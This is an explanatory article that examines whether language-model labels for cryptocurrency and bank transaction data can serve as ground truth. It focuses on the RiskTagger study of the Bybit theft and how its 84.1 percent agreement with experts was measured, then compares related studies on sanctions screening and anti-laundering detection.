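# Language-model labels for transaction data as ground truth in AI evaluation, and how to validate them against human experts

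## What is a transaction label, and what would make a model an oracle for it?

A transaction label is a category, such as "high risk" or "no risk", assigned to an account, a transfer or a bank alert. Investigators use these labels to follow stolen money, banks use them to decide what to report to the authorities, and engineers use them to train and test software for detecting financial crime. Experts used to do nearly all of this labelling by hand, which is slow. Researchers now use language models for some of it. The best-known result is in *RiskTagger* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a language-model system that labels cryptocurrency accounts and reports that its labels matched human experts' labels 84.1 percent of the time.

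Whether 84.1 percent is good enough depends on what the label means and on what someone wants to do with it.

### How money gets laundered

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) defines money laundering as the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise where they came from. The standard account has three stages, and FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, gives examples of each in its *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA)/Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Examination Manual*. Placement brings the money into the financial system, for instance by splitting cash into deposits small enough to escape reporting rules. Layering moves the money around to confuse the trail, perhaps by wiring it through accounts at several banks. Integration makes the money look legitimate, for example by attributing it to the sale of a building that the launderer bought earlier. UNODC notes that in practice the stages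 can merge or repeat, and some cases lack one.

Stolen cryptocurrency fits the scheme a little awkwardly because the money is already inside the system when the crime happens. Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas (2025), in *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3*, point out that laundering therefore often begins with layering. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Shadows*, keep all three names but redefine them. In placement, attackers move the stolen funds to addresses they control. Layering covers long chains of transfers, token swaps, and the use of bridges, which are services that move value between blockchains. In integration, the funds reach an exchange that can convert them into ordinary money, or a mixer, a service that further hides the trail.

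The theft behind the RiskTagger figure followed this course. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. According to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), they quickly converted part of it into Bitcoin and other assets and spread it over thousands of addresses on several blockchains, which is layering. The FBI expected them to do more layering and then convert the money into government-issued currency.

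Labels are also scarce at the layering stage. *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* (2023) models a theft as three sets of addresses, one for each stage. Public tags and official announcements identify the placement addresses, but the layering addresses carry no tags. In the Bybit case, Lin and colleagues found that Etherscan, a website for browsing the Ethereum blockchain, had tagged a little over seventy accounts, so people or software must label the rest.

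### What a blockchain records and what it hides

A public blockchain is a ledger that anyone can read and that is very hard to alter. It records the sending and receiving addresses of each transfer, the amount, the fee and the time, but no names. An address is a string of characters that doesn't identify a person, and anyone can generate as many as they like. Names, identity documents and internet addresses are held elsewhere, mostly by exchanges that have to identify their customers. Sarkhosh and colleagues describe how investigators obtain these records through legal process and match them to the ledger.

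The ledger is also a poor guide to what a transaction was for. Wu and colleagues give an example from the 2021 theft of $130 million from Cream Finance, a lending service. A launderer swapped one token for another in a single transaction, which triggered 134 internal transactions and nine token transfers among seven addresses. A tracer who treats every one of those transfers as a payment to someone new will mistake the trading service's internal addresses for accomplices. When money crosses a bridge to another blockchain, the ledger shows too little. The first blockchain records only that someone called the bridge's program, usually with no explicit pointer to where the money came out on the second.

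### Alerts and suspicious activity reports

A bank starts from a better position because it knows its customer's name, but it has a large volume of payments to check. Monitoring software applies rules to these payments and raises an alert when it finds something unusual, such as a large amount, an odd destination or a sudden change in behaviour. Employees can also raise alerts. An alert means only that the activity was unusual, and many turn out to be false alarms. In Australia, rules pick out the unusual transactions, bank staff decide which of those are suspicious, and a government agency then decides whether a crime took place (Rouhollahi, 2021, *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection*).

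In the United States, banks report suspicious transactions to the government in a suspicious activity report, or SAR. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* lists the triggers. The broadest covers transactions totaling $5,000 or more that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" may involve laundering, be designed to evade reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. The bank does not have to establish that a crime occurred, which is law enforcement's job. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on the bank's process for reaching such decisions more than on individual decisions.

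A filed report, used as a label, means that staff who looked into the matter found it suspicious, not that anyone proved laundering. The absence of a report means even less. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), guidance from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau and the bank regulators, a bank has no duty to write down why it decided not to file. Many "clean" labels may therefore have little or no written reasoning behind them. The law also makes both the existence and the non-existence of a report confidential, so outside researchers largely cannot obtain these labels.

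### Labels that a record can settle, and labels that it cannot

A bank's records show whether a customer deposited $9,500 in cash. Labelling that deposit "structuring" adds a claim about the customer's purpose, because structuring is the offence of arranging cash transactions to avoid the report that US banks must file above $10,000. FinCEN says a deposit near the threshold does not by itself require the bank to report it as suspicious; the bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the reporting requirement.

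The same is true of laundering. The 1988 UN convention that UNODC quotes defines it as converting or transferring property while knowing that it came from a crime, in order to conceal its origin or to help an offender escape the consequences. A ledger records neither that knowledge nor that purpose. Anyone can check the label "this address sent 5,000 ether to that one", but "this account is laundering" is a judgement about the person behind the account, and more transaction data will not make it a fact.

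Some labels fall in between, mainly labels for who controls an address. There is a true answer, but it is in someone's records, not on the blockchain. For example, the FBI published 51 Ethereum addresses it described as operated by, or closely connected to, the Bybit thieves. The list is probably right, but readers are relying on the FBI's word because the ledger alone cannot confirm it.

The distinction matters because a labeller can be wrong in different ways. RiskTagger labelled one account high-risk because it exchanged large sums with suspicious accounts, but the account belonged to Bybit, the victim. Checking a list of exchange addresses would have revealed the error. A list can't be used to decide whether an account that received a tiny sum from a thief deserves "low risk" or "no risk". Lin and colleagues describe laundering labels as contextual and subjective, and they used expert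 opinion as the standard for most accounts. Labels of this sort can only be checked against the experts' labels, called reference labels, which may themselves be mistaken.

### What it takes to be an oracle

In machine learning, "oracle" is used loosely for any source that supplies a label on request. *LAUD* (2025), a method for building classifiers from unlabelled data, allows the oracle to be a person where precision matters or a language model where some noise is tolerable. *When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) treats models, human annotators and mixtures of the two as competing oracles, each with its own cost, systematic bias and random error, and suggests estimating the errors from a small set of trusted labels.

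The second approach is sensible because it does not take the labels on trust. A labelling oracle in the strict sense is a source whose labels people accept as correct without further checking. The blockchain is an oracle for whether a transfer happened. A language model becomes an oracle for whether an account is laundering money as soon as people stop checking its labels, whether or not their trust is justified. To justify that trust, someone would have to show that the model's errors, because of their number or kind, do not change the conclusions people draw from the labels. That depends on how the labels are used, and there are three uses to distinguish.

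One use of these labels is as training data. A model labels thousands of accounts and a detector learns from them, which is the main use Lin and colleagues intended. Bad labels may produce a worse detector, but its developers can discover this by testing it on separate expert labels. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) takes this approach with mathematics questions. For the first of its two test models, GPT-4o mini labelled the training data and people labelled the test set. The two sources agreed on 90.9 to 94.8 percent of the sampled answers, depending on the dataset. Although these figures are well above 84.1 percent, the paper still advises caution about using the model's labels for evaluation.

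The second use is as an answer key, where a system under test is scored on how well it matches the labels. The system then loses points for being right where the key is wrong and gains them for repeating the key's mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows how large this effect can be on a subjective task, sorting 200 quotations under 20 headings. The same answers from the language model Llama scored 0.44 against the majority view of five human annotators and 0.62 against labels from GPT-4, on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The task used quotations rather than bank records, but laundering labels are subjective too, and there is no obvious reason why the same effect would not occur with them.

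Finally, a model can grade another system's output without a fixed answer key. For example, an AI tracer might submit a path that stolen funds took, with an explanation, and the grader would decide whether the path holds up. The grader's mistakes can depend on how the output is written, so its accuracy on one tracer may not hold for another. Its accuracy also doesn't carry over reliably between tasks. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong models agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time when judging dialogue. On the paper's own dataset, which tests checking answers against a source text, a leading commercial model was right 74.9 percent of the time.

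### Counting the errors

All of these percentages come from the same kind of table. In an invented example, experts and a model each label the same 100 accounts "laundering" or "clean".

| | Experts: laundering | Experts: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: laundering | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Model: clean | 5 | 76 | 81 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix. If the experts are right, the model caught 15 launderers, missed 5, and flagged 4 innocent accounts. We can calculate five rates from it.

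| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Share of all accounts on which model and experts give the same label | (15 + 76) / 100 = 91% |
| Sensitivity | Share of laundering accounts that the model flags | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Specificity | Share of clean accounts that the model leaves unflagged | 76 / 80 = 95% |
| Precision | Share of flagged accounts that really are laundering | 15 / 19 = 79% |
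| Prevalence | Share of all accounts that are laundering | 20 / 100 = 20% |

A program that called every account clean would reach 80 percent agreement and catch nobody, so 91 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement also depends on the mix of accounts. If we add 900 clean accounts and keep the model's sensitivity and specificity the same, it flags 49 of the 980 clean accounts. Agreement rises to 94.6 percent, but precision falls to 23 percent, so more than three in four flags are false. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of the personal questions people ask chatbots, shows the same effect in real data. Reweighting the sample to match the natural mix of questions raised a model's agreement with one expert from 75 to 89 percent.

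The arithmetic behind this is short:

agreement = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Many combinations of correct and incorrect labels give the same agreement rate. If 20 percent of accounts are laundering, a model that misses three-quarters of them can still reach 84.1 percent agreement if it almost never flags a clean account. A model that catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags nearly one clean account in five also reaches 84.1 percent. The first model would be much less useful for finding launderers, but the agreement rate doesn't show the difference. RiskTagger's labels have four grades instead of two, so its confusion matrix has sixteen cells instead of four, and a single percentage leaves out even more.

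One agreement figure is not enough to justify replacing an expert's labels with a model's. Someone would also need to know what kinds of errors the model makes, how the accounts were sampled, and how reliable the experts are, since every rate in the table takes the experts' labels as the truth.

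## How was the 84 percent agreement measured?

The 84 percent figure comes from one theft, one language model and 113 accounts, which two of the paper's own authors labelled by hand. Lin and colleagues published the paper in October 2025 and have since issued a second version, whose new title describes RiskTagger as an "Evidence-Guided LLM Agent" for analysing laundering after an incident. *ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026), a set of tasks for testing AI agents that trace stolen funds, cites the second version. The figures below come from the first version, and the second may report a different evaluation.

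### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and several people had to approve each transfer out of it. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, on 19 February 2025 the thieves broke into the servers of Safe Wallet, the service Bybit used to approve transfers, and altered the code of its web page. Two days later, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a normal transaction, but it replaced the wallet's program with one the thieves controlled. The thieves then emptied the wallet.

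They took about 401,000 ether, plus three tokens whose value follows ether's. The token values that Lin and colleagues list add up to about $1.4 billion, slightly less than the usual figure of $1.5 billion. Lawfare's *The World’s Underground Bankers* calls the theft the largest crypto heist in history. The thieves then moved the funds through intermediary wallets, bridges and decentralised exchanges, which are programs that swap one token for another without a company in the middle. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they later used mixers and then peer-to-peer vendors, platforms where users trade cryptocurrency directly with each other.

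*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for tracing agents, uses a dataset that covers 14 days of the case. The dataset contains 2.6 million transfers among 58,790 addresses, and its annotations mark 199,518 of the transfers as laundering.

The RiskTagger test had no evidence of who controlled particular accounts to check its labels against. Bybit's ongoing lawsuit might eventually produce some. Bybit (2026) announced in August that it had sued North Korea and the Lazarus Group, the hackers it accuses of the theft, and that a court had frozen some of the assets.

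### From incident reports to the first addresses

RiskTagger starts with written accounts of the theft, such as news articles and security firms' reports. Software splits each document into chunks, and a language model summarises them one by one. A second model call merges the summaries, removes duplicates, resolves conflicts and writes a structured list of clues. The most important clue is the origin address, the first address to receive the stolen money, because the tracing starts there.

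Lin and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the language model throughout. They set its temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.3. This makes the results less random, but they can still vary between runs, although the paper describes them as deterministic. Lin and colleagues report no repeat runs, so we don't know how many of the 113 labels would change in another run.

They do report 100 percent accuracy for the extraction step. The test covered eight facts about the Bybit theft:

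- the blockchain
- the attack method
- the platform affected
- the contract addresses involved
- the attacker's address
- the victim's address
- the dollar value
- the tokens stolen

Two authors compared the model's answers with the source reports and accepted all eight, with a third author available to settle disputes. Several of these facts appear in any news story about the theft. The authors also seem to have judged the answers with the model's output in front of them, which is an easier test to pass than a comparison with answers written beforehand. Even if the eight facts were a random sample, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

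### How the system grades an account

RiskTagger starts from an address and runs a loop in which one program downloads the account's transfers on its own blockchain. Another program matches deposits into bridges with withdrawals on other blockchains, so that RiskTagger can continue tracing the funds there.

The raw records are rows of addresses, amounts and timestamps, which language models handle poorly. A translation step therefore ranks the account's transactions by value and recency and keeps only the top few. It adds summary statistics, such as the number and size of incoming and outgoing transfers, and writes both the transactions and the statistics as structured text. Lin and colleagues don't specify how many transactions it keeps, which matters because the model doesn't receive the rest.

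The model then checks for signs of laundering under four headings. Lin and colleagues base the headings on the "red flags" of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-laundering standards.

| Heading | Examples of what the model looks for |
|---|---|
| Transaction patterns | Many large transfers in a short time; amounts just under a reporting limit; round sums with no business reason |
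| Fund flows | Money that arrives from many scattered addresses and quickly leaves again |
| Associated addresses | Links to mixers, darknet markets or sanctioned parties; addresses with little or no history |
| Timing and behaviour | Large transfers at night; sudden jumps in activity; activity that doesn't fit the account's stated purpose |

Some of these signs suit bank accounts better than blockchain addresses. An address has no known time zone, so nobody can tell when it is night for the owner. It usually has no stated purpose either. Someone who moves money between two of their own addresses does not trigger a bank report, so there is no reporting limit to stay under.

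After going through the headings, the model assigns one of four grades: High, Medium, Low or None. The prompt doesn't define the grades or specify how much evidence each one needs, so the boundary between Medium and High depends on the model.

Lin and colleagues print one full example, for an account that the model graded High. The account received 10,000 tokens from one address and sent them to another in two payments of exactly 5,000. That does look suspicious, but the model's explanation is flawed. It describes the account as pooling money from several sources, although a single sender supplied 99.999 percent of the value. Two of its time spans are also wrong. The incoming transfers took 36 hours by the explanation's own timestamps, not about 24, and the second payment went out after more than 19 hours, not within 16.

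RiskTagger has a self-reflection step that should catch such mistakes. The same model receives a second prompt and reviews its first assessment as an auditor would. It checks whether the assessment covers all four headings, cites specific transactions, gives a grade that fits the evidence, and accounts for contrary evidence. This may help, but it missed the errors in the printed example, and Lin and colleagues report no run without self-reflection for comparison.

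The grade also determines where the search goes next. If an account is High, every account it sent money to becomes a candidate for the next round. If it is Medium, Low or None, the search doesn't continue from it. A filter then removes duplicates and loops and prioritises candidates with recent, large or suspicious transactions, because otherwise the list would soon become unmanageable. The process repeats until it finds no new candidates or reaches a maximum depth. In the Bybit case it ended after 20 layers.

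Grading a High account as Medium is an especially serious error for the model to make in this design, because RiskTagger then misses everything downstream of that account unless another High account leads there.

### The written report and its 90 percent coverage

Finally, the model writes a report for auditors, with an overview of the theft, statistics on the accounts, typical laundering patterns and recommendations. Lin and colleagues score the report against a checklist of facts from the extraction step. A fact stated in full earns one point, and a partly stated fact earns half a point. Coverage is the total divided by the number of facts, and they report an average of 90 percent.

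It is hard to see how Lin and colleagues got 90 percent. They say the report shortened the attacker's and victim's addresses, which earns half a point each, and left out the contract addresses. If the checklist is the eight facts from the extraction test, the score is 6 out of 8, or 75 percent. Adding the three optional facts that the extractor can collect would raise it to 82 percent. The checklist would need 20 items for the same three shortfalls to give 90 percent, but Lin and colleagues don't give its length.

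The score also measures only whether the report mentions a fact. The prompt may have raised the score because it includes a worked example stating that the Bybit attack compromised a supplier and that the thieves laundered funds through a service called THORChain. The model could have copied the attack method from that example. Lin and colleagues had also planned to assess the report's clarity and practical value, but they give no figures for either.

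### Which accounts the experts checked

RiskTagger labelled 1,246 accounts as suspected of laundering, but graded 741 of them only Low, 284 Medium and 221 High. The dataset also contains 1,000 "normal controls", which RiskTagger graded None.

Lin and colleagues don't explain where the controls came from. The round number suggests that someone chose how many to include. The controls were probably drawn from accounts linked to the theft by transactions, not from Ethereum at large, because at least five of the 50 that the experts checked had dealt directly with accounts that Etherscan tags as the thieves'. Without the controls, agreement in the test would have been 79 percent.

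For the test, the authors drew a random 5 percent of the accounts in each of RiskTagger's four grades. This stratified sampling ensures that the smaller groups appear in the sample. The sample had 113 accounts: 11 High, 14 Medium, 38 Low and 50 None.

RiskTagger had already found and graded every one of these accounts. If its search missed a launderer, that launderer could not appear in the test or lower the score. The 84.1 percent therefore measures only how well the system grades the accounts it finds. Fu and colleagues list RiskTagger as having no ground-truth fund traces, which are reference records of the path the money took.

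When Fu and colleagues ran their own tracing agent on the Bybit case, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 94 percent of the transfers it submitted matched the annotations, but it found less than 1 percent of all the transfers marked as laundering. A test limited to the submitted transfers would have made the agent look excellent, because the transfers it missed would not have counted.

### Where the model and the experts disagreed

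The rows of this table show RiskTagger's grades, and the columns show the experts'.

| | Experts: High | Experts: Medium | Experts: Low | Experts: None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskTagger: High | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| RiskTagger: Medium | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| RiskTagger: Low | 0 | 5 | 33 | 0 | 38 |
| RiskTagger: None | 0 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 17 | 12 | 38 | 46 | 113 |

The two agree on 95 of the 113 accounts (the diagonal), or 84.1 percent. Some of those matches would happen by chance, especially among the many accounts with no risk.

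In 17 of the 18 disagreements, RiskTagger graded the account exactly one step lower than the experts did. It graded the remaining account the full three steps higher.

The effect is worst at the top of the scale, where the labels matter most. The experts graded 17 accounts High, but RiskTagger labeled only 10 of them High, or 59 percent. It labeled the other seven Medium, and they make up half of the 14 accounts with that label. When RiskTagger labeled an account Medium, the experts were as likely to have graded it High as Medium. Its High labels were more reliable, since the experts agreed with 10 of the 11.

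RiskTagger does much better at the simpler task of separating accounts with any risk from accounts with none. It flagged 62 of the 67 accounts that the experts considered risky and wrongly flagged one of the 46 that they didn't. That may be good enough for a first list of accounts to look at, but someone who used the labels to freeze only the High accounts would miss four in ten of them.

The low grades also cut the search short, because RiskTagger follows the money only from High accounts. It would have stopped at the seven it graded Medium. We can't estimate from the test how much this harmed the full dataset, because the sample couldn't include accounts that the search never reached.

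### Why it made these mistakes

The account that RiskTagger rated too high was Bybit's own exchange address, which the model mislabeled as a launderer's. Lin and colleagues propose adding a database of known exchange addresses to prevent such errors.

A database may also help with some of the low grades, because the experts had information that the model lacked. They traced money forwards and backwards and could look up Etherscan's tags. The model's input was a selection of one account's transactions. In the printed example, the other parties appear only as placeholders such as "[Addr-3]", and the model's output includes a note that they cannot be identified. Lin and colleagues list the use of outside tags as future work.

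They say RiskTagger graded seven High accounts Medium out of caution, because these accounts showed layering or bursts of transfers along only one laundering path. The five Medium accounts that it graded Low had few intermediaries and infrequent transfers, and the model missed their connection to the main laundering routes.

For example, RiskTagger graded one account Medium, partly because it had no direct link to a blacklisted party. Lin and colleagues present this case as a success, but they trace the account back through several intermediaries to the thieves, and forward to THORChain, where its owner converted the money into Bitcoin and another currency. They don't say what grade the experts would have given it. An investigator who could see the whole path might well have chosen High.

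The five accounts that RiskTagger graded None and the experts graded Low are harder to judge. All had made tiny or zero-value transfers and had dealt directly with accounts tagged "Bybit Exploit". Lin and colleagues treat this as laundering that the model missed. The translation step may also have contributed to the None grades, since it ranks transactions by value and drops the smallest first.

The model may also have been right about some of them. Yu and colleagues note that the records of the Bybit case include dust (transfers of negligible amounts) and address poisoning, in which someone plants look-alike addresses to mislead anyone reading the transaction history. An account can therefore have a zero-value transfer to or from a thief without ever having handled stolen money. Without a definition of the grades, nobody can say which label such an account should get.

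The same problem occurs with newer models. For a 2020 theft from the lending service Lendf.Me, Fu and colleagues' agent saw 193 transfers that the annotations marked as part of the case but left them out of its answer. All but one had a value of zero. Using a stronger model won't resolve this disagreement until someone decides whether such transfers count as part of the case.

### How the experts' labels were made

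Two authors with experience in blockchain security labelled the 113 accounts independently. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed, which is probably the most important number missing from the paper. If the experts matched each other on 95 percent of accounts, RiskTagger's 84.1 percent agreement is clearly worse than a human colleague's, but if they matched on 80 percent, RiskTagger may be about as good as a human colleague.

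The final label was a "majority vote", but two people who disagree have no majority. Perhaps a third author broke the ties, as in the extraction test, or the two talked until they agreed. The two methods could produce different reference labels for the difficult accounts, where the model is also most likely to be wrong.

Some labels did not depend on the experts' judgement, because any account that Etherscan tagged as part of the Bybit hack was automatically labelled High. A 5 percent sample would contain about four of the seventy-odd tagged accounts on average, so this rule probably decided only a minority of the 17 High labels. Lin and colleagues don't give the number, but they credit "experts and Etherscan" together for the High labels on the seven accounts that RiskTagger graded Medium. For those accounts, the test may partly have measured whether the model could predict a tag it had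 not been given.

The paper also doesn't state whether the two authors could see RiskTagger's grades while they worked. They could have seen the grades even if they worked independently of each other. People who have seen a plausible answer tend to favour it, and these two had helped to build the system they were assessing. If they did see the grades, the true agreement could be lower than 84.1 percent. Hiding the grades or asking outside investigators to label the accounts would have removed this doubt, with little extra work for 113 accounts.

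Finally, all 113 accounts come from a single theft, and a single model graded them. The Bybit thieves moved an exceptional amount of money very quickly, which may have made their accounts easier to recognise than those of a smaller, more patient group. The case was also famous. When Yu and colleagues tested agents on it, they removed the names of Bybit and the Lazarus Group, yet Anthropic's Claude Code still named the incident in 21 of 31 transcripts. Two other agents did so rarely or never. Nobody has shown that Qwen3-Max relied on news coverage in its training data, but a model labelling accounts from a new theft would have no such coverage to use.

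## How well do language models label other financial records?

GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, labelled financial records with 64 to 97 percent accuracy in several tests, depending on the task, the information it received and how the testers made the answer key. RiskTagger's 84.1 percent falls inside that range, but most of the other tests measure something different, and few compare the model with human experts.

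### Naming what a transaction did

Wu and colleagues built AMLGuard, a system that labels the operation each transaction performed before tracing the money. The five labels are approve (permission for another account to spend tokens), transfer, swap, deposit and withdraw. In their dataset of laundering cases, fixed rules identified the operation in 77 percent of transactions. A language model handled the rest, which were more complicated.

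A test of how well the model handled unfamiliar services used 200 transactions sampled from services that its reference examples did not cover. Three of the authors labelled these to provide the answer key. Three models then labelled them with and without two kinds of help.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 67.0% | 71.5% | 67.0% |
| With feedback only | 86.5% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
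| With retrieved examples only | 83.5% | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| With both | 97.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

The retrieved examples are human-labelled transactions with a similar flow of tokens. The feedback comes from a program that checks whether the token movements in the model's answer appear in the ledger and fit the operation. In a swap, for instance, the address that receives the new token can't send it on later in the transaction. If an answer fails, the program describes the error and the model tries again, up to three times.

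Together the two aids raised accuracy by 25 to 30 points and cost at most a fifth of a cent more per transaction. The choice of model changed accuracy by at most five points.

The feedback works because the ledger contains most of the information needed to decide the answer. Some boundaries between categories are still conventions. For example, Wu and colleagues count adding money to a trading pool as a swap, but someone else might not. But once they had written the definitions down, a program could reject many wrong answers, though it couldn't prove the remaining ones right.

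A check against the ledger could have caught the wrong time spans in RiskTagger's printed explanation, but not a wrong grade, because no program can look up whether an account deserves Medium or High. Retrieved examples might help more with grading if experts had graded them first.

### Matching names against sanctions lists

There is also a true answer to whether two records describe the same person, although the records may not contain enough information to settle it. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 pairs of records from OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists and other watchlists. Each pair is labeled as a match or a non-match. GPT-4o scored 99.0 percent on F1, a measure that balances missed matches against false ones, compared with 91.3 percent for the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had been using.

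These scores are somewhat inflated. Full-time analysts judged only two-thirds of the pairs. Software labelled the rest automatically when the analysts merged related records, and all of those pairs are matches. Answering "match" every time therefore scores 87.0 percent on the full dataset, but would score only about 79 percent on the pairs that analysts judged. GPT-4o clearly beats the rules, but it would probably score below 99 percent on the analysts' pairs alone.

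Deciding whether to clear a sanctions alert is harder, because wrongly clearing a sanctioned person is much worse than wrongly investigating an innocent one. Banks' screening software compares customers' names with sanctions lists and raises mostly false alerts. A junior analyst clears the alerts where the customer is plainly someone else and escalates the rest. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) gave this job to three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers. Huyut registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study data.

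Huyut generated 12,200 synthetic customers from the UK and EU lists and used no real ones. Of these, 1,200 were listed people. Many of them had respelled or mistyped names, and half had a small error in the date of birth. The other 11,000 were innocent, including namesakes and people with similar surnames. A 291-word policy let a model clear an alert only if the date of birth clearly conflicted or the name was clearly a different one. The correct answer followed from the policy and from how Huyut had built each customer, and no analysts were involved. For comparison, a simple rule cleared customers with conflicting dates and escalated everyone else.

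| | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared | Listed people wrongly cleared, after removing faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The models saved a lot of work, mainly because they could tell whether two names were different surnames or different spellings of the same one. All three models passed the safety test, which required a model's miss rate to be at most two percentage points above the rule's, allowing for sampling error.

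But the rule should not have missed anyone, because Huyut had meant to give no listed person a conflicting date. A bug in the program that created small date errors caused the misses. The program changed one digit of the day, and when this produced an impossible or very late day, it used the 18th instead. A listed person born on the 30th could become a customer born on the 18th, which counts as a conflict under the policy. This happened to 21 customers. The rule lost points for clearing them, as the policy required, while the models gained points for escalating nearly all of them, against the policy. Without these customers, the models' miss rates could plausibly be 2.5 to 3.2 points above the rule's, so none of the models passed.

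Twenty-one faulty records out of 12,200 reversed the safety result. Huyut found them only because the rule was known in advance to deserve a perfect score. The pilot contained two such records and gave the rule a miss rate of 1.8 percent, but Huyut did not investigate it then. Anyone who builds an answer key can run a baseline with a known correct score with almost no effort.

The models also made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek mostly treated small date errors as conflicts, although the policy says they are not. Gemma often treated names as different because of a typing error or a change in word order. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen gave an assessment of the customer that called for escalation but cleared the alert. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have missed these errors, but a program could easily compare the explanation with the decision.

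These miss rates cover only people for whom the screening software raised an alert. The software had already missed 6.9 percent of the listed people, including 31 percent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names.

### Recognising laundering in simulated data

Models do much worse at recognising laundering itself. Researchers can rarely get real bank records, so most of these studies use simulated ones. The simulator's designers decided which customers would launder money, so the labels need no expert judgement. A high score means the model can recover the simulator's patterns, but an investigator might still disagree with it about a real account.

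*Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (Pirmorad, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 2,000 simulated transactions, half of them laundering, with twelve worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o labeled 63.7 percent of the transactions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and wrongly flagged about 40 percent of the clean ones. It found about 80 percent of simple patterns, such as "fan-out", where one account pays many others, but only 54 percent of irregular ones.

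Pirmorad concludes that language models can "emulate analyst-style logic", but the study didn't compare GPT-4o with any analysts. The study's sample output is also doubtful, because GPT-4o labels the case as fan-out but describes one account repeatedly paying a single other account.

*Toward An Agentic Approach in Anti-Money Laundering Investigation for Typology Classification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests whether a model can classify the laundering in simulated accounts as structuring, layering or integration. A single model got 22.89 percent right, which is worse than guessing among three equally common labels. Splitting the task between two models raised this to 72.24 percent. The first model detected integration with 99.67 percent accuracy. The second, trained by reinforcement learning, distinguished layering from structuring with 70.50 percent accuracy.

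The simulator may explain much of this gap. In the dataset, as described in *AMLNet* (2025), simple integration is one payment of at least $20,000 to a shell company. Structuring splits a sum into nearly equal payments below $9,500, and simple layering splits it among two or three accounts. One large payment is easy to spot, but a detector could easily confuse the two kinds of splitting. Integration also seems to be rare. If all three accuracy figures come from the same test set, it makes up about 6 percent of cases, so a detector that never reported it would be right about 94 percent of the time.

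Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested models on a task closer to a bank's daily work, deciding whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate an alert. On escalation, a language model alone had an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.56 for a conventional model trained on the network of transactions. The language model's F1 rose to 0.59 when it received relevant policies, customer details and similar cases and had to cite them. Adding a check that removes or changes key evidence to see whether the answer changes as it should raised the F1 to 0.62.

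Retrieved information helped here, as it did in AMLGuard, but nearly half of the final system's escalations were still false, and it missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts. The "monitor" labels are also weak. Public datasets mostly distinguish suspicious from normal, so the study had to use score thresholds to decide which alerts belonged in that category. No investigator reviewed the explanations. Torres and colleagues measured whether the citations pointed to real evidence, which 98 percent did, and suggest expert review as a stronger test.

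### Annotations that nobody checked

Some researchers use a model's labels without measuring their accuracy. Na, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate cryptocurrency transactions with an anomaly type, subtypes, keywords and a short explanation. They used these annotations to help train detectors. They call the model's role "non-labeling", although assigning an anomaly type is labeling in the ordinary sense.

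Na and colleagues report no human check of the annotations. Their panel of 24 professionals instead rated how clear and trustworthy two styles of explanation seemed for two flagged cases. Adding the annotations and some news context raised one detector's F1 from 0.78 to nearly 1.00. The annotations may be very informative, or they may have revealed the correct answers to the detector, although the researchers kept the anomaly type out of its direct inputs. Having a few of the professionals label a sample of transactions would have helped to show which explanation is right.

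The Singaporean bank OCBC uses a language model more cautiously. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's live system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A conventional classifier, trained on police seizure orders and analysts' past decisions, flags customers. The language model only writes a readable explanation of the ten factors that most influenced the classifier, and an analyst makes the decision.

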